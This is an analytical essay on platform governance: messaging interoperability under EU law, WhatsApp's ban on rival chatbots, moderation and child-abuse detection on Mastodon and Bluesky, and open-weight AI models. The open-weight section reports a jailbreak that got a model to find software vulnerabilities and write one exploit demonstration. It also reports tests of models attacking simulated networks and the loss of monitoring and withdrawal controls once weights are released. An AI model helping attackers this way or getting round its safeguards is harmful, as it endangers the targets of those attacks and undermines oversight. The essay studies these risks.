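The server bridge is the worst of the four designs for privacy and the easiest to moderate. The other three require handling abuse in messages that no company can read.

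### Policing messages that nobody can read

WhatsApp bans nearly 100 million accounts a year, according to Blessing and Anderson. It relies on user reports and on metadata, which can show, for example, that a new account is suddenly messaging thousands of strangers. It also uses metadata, including profile and chat descriptions, to ban more than 300,000 accounts a month for sharing child sexual abuse material.

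Both methods become harder across two services. Suppose Ben sends Ana abusive messages from Balsio. WhatsApp can hide them, but only Balsio can close his account. When somebody reports a message within WhatsApp, the app automatically sends the company readable copies of that message and the five before it. Passing these on to Balsio would share six of Ana's private messages with a company she never chose, but without them Balsio would have little evidence to act on. Meta also stamps messages cryptographically so that users can't fake a report, and Balsio would need to support this.

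Another example is WhatsApp's limit on how often people can forward a message, which slows the spread of hoaxes. If a message passes through an app that doesn't count forwards, WhatsApp could treat it as new when it returns.

One proposal would have the sender's company filter out spam before it removes the metadata and passes the message on. This protects privacy, but the recipient's company must rely on a competitor to filter well. If the competitor is careless, the only real remedy is to disconnect it, and Blessing and Anderson note that it was unclear how quickly the Commission would allow that. The EFF has warned that criminals could create a fake messaging service, fill it with invented users and ask to connect. A gatekeeper would protect its users poorly if it had to wait weeks for permission to disconnect such a service.

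### Who has connected

The first links opened in November 2025. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) named two partners, BirdyChat (now Balsio) and Haiket, and said that users could exchange text, images, voice messages, videos and files. But in January 2026, *WhatsApp startet mit der Integration von Drittanbieter-Chats* reported that German users could apparently connect only to BirdyChat. In its March compliance report, Meta (2026) still described Haiket as in advanced beta testing.

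Group chats took longer. Meta said it had launched its part of the system by the legal deadline, but a partner also had to support it. On 4 December 2026, almost 15 months after the deadline, *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (Stan, 2026) reported that group chats had opened, but only with Balsio.

It is hard to judge how many people use other apps to message WhatsApp users. BirdyChat opened to a waiting list of 50,000, according to PPC Land, but that only shows interest in the app. The number of partners is clearer evidence of take-up. More than two and a half years after the duty began, Meta had named two, and neither was a major rival.

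Signal and Threema declined to connect, citing security and privacy, according to Avaz's *WhatsApp sada omogućava korisnicima iz EU slanje poruka na neke druge aplikacije*, which draws on the German technology site Heise. Meta's design gives them grounds for concern, because direct connections would show Meta which of their users write to WhatsApp users and when, and a proxy would require them to handle that metadata themselves. They may also have commercial reasons, since someone who can reach a Signal user from WhatsApp has less reason to install Signal.

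Engineering is another obstacle. According to *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (2025), even basic messaging between encrypted services still required substantial work. A small company that does this work gains only a limited audience, because its users can't reach WhatsApp users outside Europe, or those in Europe who haven't turned on third-party chats.

Privacy campaigners have good reasons to want people to opt in. Many people use different apps for work and family, and joining one does not mean agreeing to hear from strangers on all the others. But an opt-in weakens the pressure on WhatsApp. The user in the earlier example valued her contacts at 40 and the trouble of moving at 5. If she can reach only a tenth of those contacts after moving, she loses 36 + 5 = 41 by leaving, compared with 45 when the services were separate.

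### Closing WhatsApp to rival chatbots

Chatbots connect to WhatsApp differently, through the WhatsApp Business API. Since 2018 it has let companies connect their systems to WhatsApp, for instance to answer customers or confirm bookings, and Meta charges for various kinds of message. ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and smaller AI services also used it, so people could ask a chatbot questions in an ordinary chat. OpenAI said that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way. Meta had encouraged such services and given some of them technical support, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*.

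On 15 October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to bar AI providers if AI was the main service they offered on the app. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. Other businesses could still use outside AI models to support their services. An airline, for example, could use one to answer questions about baggage. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available to WhatsApp users.

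Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. It extended the case to the new terms and imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation (Wolters Kluwer, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*). By February 2026, Italy and Brazil had both secured exemptions from the ban (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*).

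The European Commission moved more slowly, opening its own investigation in December 2025 under ordinary competition law instead of the Digital Markets Act. In February 2026 it told Meta that it might impose interim measures. On 4 March Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee had much the same effect as the ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission says that Meta appears to have abused a dominant position, but it has yet to make a final decision. The order lasts until that decision or June 2029, whichever comes first.

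Meta said it would appeal. ChatGPT has since returned to WhatsApp, according to t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026).

### Meta's reasons and the authorities' answers

Meta first argues that chatbots don't need WhatsApp, and that the Commission wrongly assumes the business API is a "key distribution channel" for them. The Commission considers WhatsApp an important way to reach consumers in a market where small firms can still challenge large ones. Both positions have some merit, since ChatGPT has its own popular app, but a start-up may depend much more on an app that its customers already have open.

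Meta also cited technical pressures. The Commission rejected this as a justification for exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The argument looks weak because Meta's terms sorted companies by what they offered instead of how much traffic they generated. The terms barred a small AI assistant but allowed a large airline's customer service bot, which could send far more messages. A traffic limit would have addressed the problem more directly.

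Meta's complaint about money is stronger. It said the order lets OpenAI and other huge companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (quoted in Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Carrying millions of conversations costs money, and a fee that covered the cost would not be unreasonable. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said Meta's fee was too high for competitors to sustain but gave no details. Turkey's competition authority ordered Meta not to make access "practically or economically unviable". That seems to leave room for a modest fee, whereas the Commission's order does not.

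None of these arguments is about protecting users. A chatbot with a WhatsApp account has much less access than an assistant that can operate a phone, since it mainly receives what people choose to send it. The safety case for Google's restrictions on Android assistants is therefore stronger than the one for Meta's ban.

Meta's earlier openness also counted against it. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that a dominant firm that refuses access from the outset generally breaks EU law only if rivals can't do without that access. The threshold can be lower when the firm withdraws access it has already given. The lower threshold protects companies that built a business on the old terms, but it may also make other platforms more reluctant to open their systems.

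### Security on WhatsApp's terms

The law uses WhatsApp's level of security as the benchmark for linked messaging. A less secure app has to improve before it can connect, while one that exposes less metadata than WhatsApp has to accept weaker privacy for its linked chats or stay out. This arrangement can protect WhatsApp's users and still attract only partners too small to threaten WhatsApp.

This can happen even if Meta is acting in good faith. Direct connections help it catch spammers, and they also give it information about its rivals' users. A regulator could keep much of the spam protection and limit what Meta gains from the information by checking that Meta uses this metadata only to deliver messages and stop abuse. Independent cryptographers could also decide whether a rival's protocol is as secure as Signal's.

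Meta would still need the power to disconnect a fake or compromised service at once, with a quick outside review afterwards, as for assistants on Android. The chatbot case moved much more slowly, with nearly five months between the ban on existing chatbots and the Commission's order, even though the Commission was using an emergency power. OpenAI could withstand that delay, but a small messaging app might not survive if its users were cut off from everyone on WhatsApp for that long.

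## Mastodon and Bluesky: moderation without a central operator

Mastodon and Bluesky are social networks for short public messages, much like X (formerly Twitter). Nobody runs all of Mastodon, which is free software that anyone can install on a server. In May 2025 its official directory listed about 8,700 servers (Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols*). Bluesky's protocol also allows different organisations to run different parts of the network, although one company, Bluesky Social, still runs most of it.

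Mastodon has no central operator that can ban a spammer from the whole network, as Meta can on WhatsApp. The administrators of each server, usually volunteers, decide what to remove or hide for their own users. This prevents one owner from imposing rules on everybody, but it also makes it harder to remove material that no server should carry, such as images of child abuse.

### How a post travels

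Mastodon's servers exchange posts through ActivityPub, a protocol that the World Wide Web Consortium published as a web standard in 2018. Other apps, such as Pixelfed for photos, also use it, and people call the combined network the fediverse.

Suppose Carla has an account on a gardening server, and Dev follows her from a server in Lisbon. When Carla posts a photo, her server stores it and sends the post to the Lisbon server, which keeps its own copy and shows it to Dev. The gardening server's moderators can delete the photo or close Carla's account, but they can only request that the Lisbon server delete its copy. The Lisbon moderators can remove their server's copy but not the original.

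They can also act against the whole gardening server by filtering what it sends, showing its posts only to people who already follow their authors, or blocking it completely, which users call defederating.

On Bluesky, which uses the AT Protocol, Carla's photo would go to her personal data server, which stores her account and posts. A relay gathers posts from all connected servers and sends them out as one stream, and Dev's app shows him the parts he wants. Separate labelling services can attach labels such as "Hate Speech" to posts or accounts. Dev chooses which services to subscribe to and whether his app hides labelled posts or puts a warning in front of them.

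| Who | Powers on Mastodon | Powers on Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Author's server | Delete the post or close the account | Delete the post or close the account |
| Relay | Servers can exchange posts without one | Stop carrying an account or a server |
| Reader's server | Hide a post, or limit or block the author's whole server | Filter what arrives from the relay |
| App | Usually follows the server's decisions | Decide what to show and in what order |
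| Labelling service | Not part of the usual design | Add labels, but not delete anything |
| Reader | Mute or block accounts | Mute or block accounts, and choose labelling services |

Labels work well for material that some people want to avoid and others want to see, such as nudity. They do little against people who trade stolen photos, because those people won't subscribe to a label that hides the photos.

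### Who holds the controls

Oshinowo and colleagues compared ActivityPub, the AT Protocol and two other protocols by reading their documentation, using the apps and interviewing ten people who knew them well. They asked who controls users' identities, the content users see, and the infrastructure.

On Mastodon, a server's administrator usually controls all of these. If Carla's administrator bans her or stops paying the bills, she can lose her account. If she moves to another server beforehand, her followers will follow her new account automatically, but her old posts stay behind.

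Bluesky separates these functions. Carla could keep her account on one company's server, read posts through another company's app and rely on a charity's labels. She could also move her account and her identity keys, the cryptographic codes that prove the account is hers, to another server. Bluesky calls this "credible exit". But moving takes some technical knowledge, and until she moves, her server normally holds the keys. Nostr, another of the four protocols, gives users their own keys from the start, so administrators can't lock them out, but nobody can help them if they lose the keys.

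Much of this separation is still theoretical. Oshinowo and colleagues found that most people used Bluesky's own app and developers depended on the company's relay because running another was expensive. One of the company's engineers told them he hoped somebody would start another app if Bluesky's went bad.

Both networks are concentrated, but it is harder to say by how much. Huang (2024), in *Decentralized social networks and the future of free speech online*, cites research in which 5 per cent of Mastodon's servers hosted 90.6 per cent of its users. If that ratio held for the 8,700 servers of 2025, about 435 would host nine-tenths of the users. That would still leave many independent administrators, unless a few of the 435 were much larger than the rest. Oshinowo and colleagues describe one server, mastodon.social, owned by the organisation that develops Mastodon, as a central gathering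 point.

Bluesky grew from 25.94 million to 41.41 million users during 2025, according to its transparency report (Bluesky 2026). Soon after the 2024 American election, DiResta described it in *The Great Decentralization* as still largely a single server run by the development team. If the company still hosts more than half of the accounts, Bluesky's Nakamoto coefficient for hosting is 1, the same as Facebook's, although Facebook's users, unlike Bluesky's, cannot move their accounts elsewhere.

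### Moderation by thousands of small decisions

In *Moderating the Fediverse*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein uses what he calls the moderator's trilemma to defend Mastodon's arrangement. He argues that a platform can't have a large and varied membership, one set of rules, and few angry users all at once. Facebook keeps its size and its single set of rules and tolerates the anger, while Mastodon gives up the single set of rules.

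Each server sets its own rules, an arrangement Rozenshtein calls content-moderation subsidiarity. For example, mastodon.social bans racism, harassment and anything illegal in Germany, where it is hosted. Switter, a server for sex workers, allowed advertisements that most other servers banned. Users who dislike their server's rules can move to another server and keep their followers, which gives administrators a reason to listen to them.

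Reddit also lets volunteers moderate its forums, but the company can overrule them, as it did in 2020 when it closed a large forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Rozenshtein argues that Mastodon's users are better protected because their independence comes from the network's design, so no company can withdraw it.

His main test case is Gab, a social network popular with the far right. In 2019 Gab switched to Mastodon's software, largely to get around Apple's and Google's bans on its app. Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's founder, could not expel it. "I do not have the control," he said. But the most popular servers blocked Gab one after another, until more than 99 per cent of its users were interacting only with each other. Gab then disconnected itself from the remaining servers.

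This worked well for Mastodon's users, who no longer had to see Gab's posts. But it did not shut Gab down, which DiResta says continued to grow, and it could not protect outsiders from harassment by Gab's users.

Rozenshtein recognises this limit. He separates speech that some people find offensive and others consider legitimate from material that almost nobody defends, such as child abuse images and spam. For contested speech, he thinks that letting people speak and others avoid them may be the best available arrangement. He leaves open whether the fediverse can cope with the rest. He hopes that automatic scanning and the police will deal with much of this material, and expects that some servers may have to merge to afford moderation.

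Administrators can't each investigate thousands of other servers, so many rely on shared blocklists. The non-profit IFTAS (Independent Federated Trust and Safety), which supports volunteer moderators, built FediCheck, a tool that let administrators subscribe to other people's lists and apply them automatically.

Shared blocklists save much work, but they give power to whoever edits a popular one. If a thousand servers copy a list without checking it, its editor can cut off a small server from all of them in an afternoon, by mistake or because of a grudge, and the small server's users may never find out why. Huang worries that such coordination could eventually produce a "super moderator" that suppresses unpopular minorities. FediCheck reduced the risk by letting administrators review a list before using it, but volunteers use shared lists because they have little time for reviewing.

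### The search for child abuse images

In *Child Safety on Federated Social Media*, Thiel and DiResta (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for known child abuse images in two days of public posts from the 25 largest Mastodon servers they could access. They used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that turns each picture into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of previously identified abuse images. This way, they didn't have to look at the pictures or store them.

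The researchers found 112 matches in about 325,000 posts, or roughly 34 per 100,000. They found the first after about five minutes. We Distribute's *Digesting the “Child Safety on Federated Social Media” Report* says a further 554 posts combined sexually explicit images with words or hashtags common among people who exploit children. It also says the 20 hashtags most associated with such exploitation appeared on 713 posts with pictures or video and 1,217 without. The researchers reported the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

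David Thiel, one of the researchers, said the matches came mainly from a single Japanese server, so Euronews (2023) was misleading when it described Mastodon as "teeming" with the material. But Thiel also found that some of the posts had spread to other servers, and that several matches came from large mainstream ones.

The study covered two days of public posts on 25 servers, so it doesn't show what was happening in private messages or on the thousands of smaller servers. PhotoDNA also misses new images, so the true number was probably higher. The study did not run the same test on a centralised network, so it doesn't show whether federation makes the problem worse. According to We Distribute, the researchers said such material appears much more often on Instagram and Twitter, though both are far larger.

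The study's more lasting findings concern how federation works. Some servers removed abusive posts but did not consistently tell the servers that had received them, so those servers may have unknowingly kept copies. Thiel called defederation "a blunt instrument" that lets the damage continue, because a blocked server keeps operating with fewer outsiders watching. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media* adds that the standard detection tools were built for centrally managed services. The organisations that supply these tools vet each applicant and would probably struggle to do so for thousands of volunteers.

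### A shared detection service and its closure

IFTAS tried to solve this problem by checking images on behalf of many servers. More than 50 signed up, according to Fediverse Report's *Last Week in Fediverse*, and eight took part in a pilot whose main phase lasted 26 weeks. They sent 3.9 million posts containing 1.86 million media files. After people reviewed the matches, IFTAS reported 80 files to the American clearing house, all showing real victims (IFTAS, *Content Classification System Post Mortem*, 2025).

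That is 4.29 files per 100,000, or about 2 for every 100,000 posts. Stanford's rate was about 17 times higher, but this doesn't mean that Mastodon had become safer, because the eight servers had volunteered for scanning, while most of Stanford's matches came from one server that probably would not have volunteered. IFTAS estimated that the whole network, with 1.6 billion posts, held "many tens of thousands" of copies of known abuse images. Applying the pilot's rate to every post gives about 33,000.

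The pilot also found that some people opened accounts to advertise abuse material before moving to an encrypted app to sell it. Moderators normally learn about private messages only when a recipient reports them. Buyers don't report these messages, so automatic matching may be the only way to find the images.

IFTAS closed the service in March 2025 because it couldn't pay for it. The technology alone cost more than $60,000 a year. The organisation's planned budget for 2025–26, including legal advice and human reviewers, was $1.2 million, and it had no committed funding (IFTAS, *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work*, 2025). It also shut down FediCheck, whose code it published, and a labelling service it ran for Bluesky (IFTAS, 2025).

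These sums are enormous for a volunteer. One administrator quoted by Huang spent about $30 a month on a server for 50 people. But $1.2 million divided among 8,700 servers is only about $138 each. A federation cannot tax its servers, so every administrator could benefit from such a service while hoping that the others would pay. A central platform can spend its own revenue. Meta said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since the 2016 American election.

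Other organisations now offer parts of what IFTAS provided. In July 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, released a tool that checks uploads against the charity's database and blocks known child sexual abuse images before a server stores them. According to IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025), the tool is meant for small services without their own moderation systems. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, scans its customers' images for free. ROOST develops open-source safety tools for small and medium-sized teams.

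In April 2026 Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Fund awarded Mastodon €614,000 to improve its software and the wider network over two years, including €90,000 for other fediverse projects that adopt the resulting protocols (Mastodon (2026)). Software can make detection easier, but people still have to review uncertain matches and deal with the police.

Shared detection centralises one decision, since whoever maintains the hash list determines what every participating server blocks. This is easier to accept for child abuse images than for most other material, because there is little disagreement about whether to remove them. But We Distribute points out that Microsoft and Facebook have also used PhotoDNA against "terrorist and violent extremist" content, a category that governments define very differently. A scheme that servers joined for one purpose should therefore need their agreement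 before it adds another.

### Age checks and accountability

Laws that require social networks to check users' ages depend on an operator who can carry out the checks, and Bluesky largely has one. The company built separate age-check arrangements for the United Kingdom, Australia and several American states, according to Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report Overview*. It first responded to Mississippi's law by blocking access from the state, because it considered the requirements too damaging to privacy. Later in 2025 it built a new system and restored access for adults.

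Bluesky could make that decision only for the services it runs. If another company runs its own app on the AT Protocol, Mississippi has to deal with that company separately. This matters little now because most people use Bluesky's app, but it would matter more if the network became as decentralised as its designers intend.

Mastodon's developers have much less control. They can set an age policy for mastodon.social and add features that help other administrators comply, but they can't make thousands of servers check users' ages or block a state, for the same reason that Rochko couldn't expel Gab. Each administrator has to work out which laws apply. One who runs a server for 50 friends may have to choose between collecting proof of age, blocking whole countries and closing. IFTAS's *January 2025 Update* (2025) reported that fear of Britain's Online Safety Act was causing a number of sites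 to shut down. IFTAS was considering a guide to the Act for decentralised services and had opened talks with Ofcom, the regulator, but soon warned that its lack of money would halt such work.

A regulator can still find people to hold to account. Rozenshtein points out that servers, moderators and users are all physically in some country, whose authorities can prosecute the people involved. Even the prospect of a law can lead a server to close. Switter, which opened in 2018, was the third-largest Mastodon server by the time it closed in 2022. Its organisers had decided that new laws on online safety and trafficking in the United States, Britain and Australia were making it too hard to continue. Its users lost a place to advertise that most other servers would not give them.

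Authorities could also pressure hosting companies, since most Mastodon servers rely on a few of them, according to research that Huang cites. That would be quick, but a company that can't moderate individual posts may have to disconnect the whole server.

Malicious users could also exploit strict penalties on administrators. IFTAS knows of several cases in which people uploaded child abuse images to a server so that they could report the server to the authorities. If storing such an image is enough for a conviction, anyone with a grudge could get an administrator convicted this way. The law could instead require administrators to scan for known images and to remove and report them promptly, provided small servers can get the scanning tools. On Bluesky, where several organisations may handle the same post, the company storing it could have that duty, and the company running the app could be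 responsible for age checks.

### One owner's rules, or none for the whole network

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and quickly changed how it was governed. According to DiResta, he offered an amnesty to banned users, including avowed neo-Nazis, and allowed posts that the previous moderators had restricted, such as unfounded rumours of rigged elections. The changes applied to all users at once. People who objected could leave, and many did, but they couldn't take their followers with them.

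The owner of a Mastodon server could change its rules just as suddenly, but only for the people on that server, who could then move. Bluesky is in between, because a new owner of the company could change the rules in the app that most people use. Its users would be much better protected if a rival app and relay were already running.

Central moderation is better at handling large numbers of reports quickly. Bluesky's moderators worked around the clock in 2025, reviewed 9.97 million user reports and removed 2.45 million items. In a survey of the fediverse that Huang cites, only 17 per cent of servers had moderators available 24 hours a day. On the other servers, someone's home address posted at night may stay up until a volunteer moderator is available.

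Huang judges decentralised networks by three purposes of free speech: knowledge, democracy and autonomy. He thinks they help knowledge by making it harder for false claims to reach millions of people, but they lack institutions to check claims or verify experts. They help democracy because a government can't silence a speaker by pressuring one company, and because members practise governing themselves. But scattered communities find it harder to hold a national debate. Rozenshtein is less worried about this, because people can read posts from other servers and even strong partisans often look for opposing views.

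As for autonomy, users get more choice, but Huang warns that this can be an "illusion of control" if they lack the time or knowledge to use it. Many newcomers to Mastodon find even choosing a server confusing. Huang concludes that decentralisation can help or harm each of these values, depending on the details of its design.

His argument about false claims applies better to Mastodon than to Bluesky, whose relay makes posts from every server available across the network. He also credits decentralisation with removing algorithms that promote whatever keeps people scrolling. Mastodon shows posts chronologically, but its developers chose that, and a centralised network could do the same.

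A dispute on Bluesky in December 2024 suggests that many users want central moderators even when they have good tools of their own. A well-known journalist had become active there, and some users considered his articles on transgender healthcare harmful. Tens of thousands of people blocked him, and labelling services let others hide his posts. Some shared blocklists also covered everyone who followed him, including reporters who follow people they disagree with. Many users were still dissatisfied and petitioned the company to ban him. He also complained to the company's moderators about threats and the publication of his private information.

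The petitioners could already avoid his posts, so banning him would mainly have stopped other people from reading them. His complaint was different, because blocking the people who threatened him would not have stopped them from sharing his private information. He needed a moderator who could remove that information for everyone, and on Mastodon he might have had to ask the administrator of every server that held a copy.

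## Open-weight models: releases that cannot be recalled

Mastodon users can ask each server's administrator to delete its copy of a post, but nobody can ask everyone who holds a copy of a downloadable AI model to delete it, because there is no list of who they are.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead, so users can change the model and pass it on. In mid-2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies, including Z.ai (the GLM models), Moonshot (Kimi) and DeepSeek.

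### Which controls survive release

Where a model is running determines what anyone can do when a criminal asks it for help breaking into a hospital's network.

| Control | Served by its developer | Copy run by a hosting company | Copy on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can record the request | The host can record it, but the developer can't | Only the user sees it |
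| Suspension | The developer can close his account | The host can close his account, and he can try another host | Nobody can cut him off |
| Patching | The developer can change the model for everyone | The host decides whether to install a new version | The user decides |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The host can stop offering it | Nobody can take it back |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these controls as permanent. That is true of the developer's own controls, but the middle column also matters because many people use open-weight models without downloading them. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4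 terabytes, far more than a laptop can hold in memory. Most users will therefore rent access from a host, and Moonshot's licence requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with it. That requirement gives Moonshot some influence over law-abiding hosts, but none over a criminal group that can afford its own machines.

Patching fails because the users a safeguard is meant to stop have no reason to install a better one, and they can keep the old version of the model for as long as they like. People usually install security updates to protect themselves, but a safeguard in an AI model often protects other people from the user.

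### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it can have a model withdrawn when the developer serves it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff. The order was an export control, which The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* attributes to the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

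The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to make a model bypass its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his team had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

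If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, foreign users could have kept their copies despite the order three days later. A new filter would have protected only those who chose to install it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to follow a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, but its complaint fits the procedural definition of arbitrary power discussed earlier, because people could not have known beforehand which rules governed the decision.

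### What people gain from open weights

Fable 5's customers lost access to it for 19 days because of a report that most of them had nothing to do with. A company that runs a downloaded model doesn't face that risk. The model will keep working the same way even if its supplier goes bankrupt, raises prices or gets into a dispute with a government. The company can also keep the version it tested its software on, which a provider might retire from its own service.

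Open-weight models also offer privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this policy hurts it with customers. A law firm that has promised to keep clients' documents on its own premises might have to refuse those terms. It could instead process the documents with an open-weight model on its own server and send nothing to the developer. The same privacy protects criminals, because the developer cannot see their requests either.

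Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8. Moonshot was still serving K3 itself then, so some of the saving probably came from competition or subsidy rather than open weights. Once the weights are public, though, hosts can compete to run the same model.

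Outside researchers can examine a downloaded model in ways that an API does not allow. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 without depending on Z.ai for access. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that the center downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat those tests on exactly the same model.

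Open weights make customers less dependent on a few American companies, which may explain some of the opposition to open-weight models. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argues that the heads of American labs would not lobby against these models unless they saw them as serious competition. He may be right about their motives, but a company can have a commercial reason to point out a real danger, as Apple and Google may with AI assistants. Customers still depend on whoever trains the next model. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, they could keep using Kimi K3 but would need another supplier to get anything better.

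### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open-weight releases should be judged by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Showing that a criminal could use a model is not enough, since he could also use a search engine. If 20 in every 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with existing tools and 23 would succeed with a new model, the marginal risk is 3 in 1,000. Estimating it requires knowing what attackers can already do and how well existing defences would cope, and Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of open models had not established this.

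Anthropic used the same reasoning to defend Fable 5. It repeated the tests in Amazon's report and found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the one exploit demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, though a comparison by someone other than Anthropic would be better.

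How much risk an open-weight release adds depends heavily on which existing tools it is compared with. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Compared with those models, K3 seems to add no risk.

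But the agencies had switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the test, which an ordinary customer can't do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an attacker who wants an unmonitored model, K3 should be compared with GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model on these tests, which reached step 11 on average. K3 therefore adds some risk, but the simulation exaggerates what it could do to a well-run company, because the network had no defenders and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms.

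Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss a cumulative increase. If 20 attackers per 1,000 succeed at the start and ten successive models each add 3, the number rises to 50, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little. A regulator concerned with the total increase would have to compare each release with a fixed starting point as well as with the release before it.

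### How far open models trail

Developers of closed models can monitor and withdraw them, so it matters how long open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates this lag with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch compared the best open-weight model with earlier leading models to find the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in Epoch's earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

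"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard, because an open model can meet it while scoring somewhat lower. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch says even that estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

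AISI measured only cybersecurity. It gave models 70 short tasks that tested particular skills, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on simulated networks. It then looked for the closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases. As the table shows, CAISI and AISI reached fairly different figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly because CAISI measured a wider range of abilities.

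| Model and source | What was measured | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model each day (Epoch AI) | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | General ability | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | General ability | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (AISI) | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
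| DeepSeek V4 Pro (AISI) | Simulated network | At least 7 months |

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from the short tasks, and AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the main network than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was already behind the leaders, so it may be more than seven months behind them.

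The lag could also change quickly. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match them. Open developers may also be "distilling" closed models, which means training their own models on the closed models' answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the American government, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's work. If he is right, closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting and banning the accounts that collect those answers.

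### What defenders can do in four months

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. When a closed model becomes good at finding software flaws, companies can use it to fix their own software before attackers have an equally good model that nobody supervises.

Four months is plenty of time for a company that installs every update within a few weeks, but much too short for equipment that people rarely update. Suppose the maker of a hospital scanner issues one update a year, at a date unrelated to AI releases. The next update has a one in three chance of arriving within four months, so about two-thirds of such scanners would still have a newly discovered flaw when the open model appeared. With a ten-month lag, one in six would still have it.

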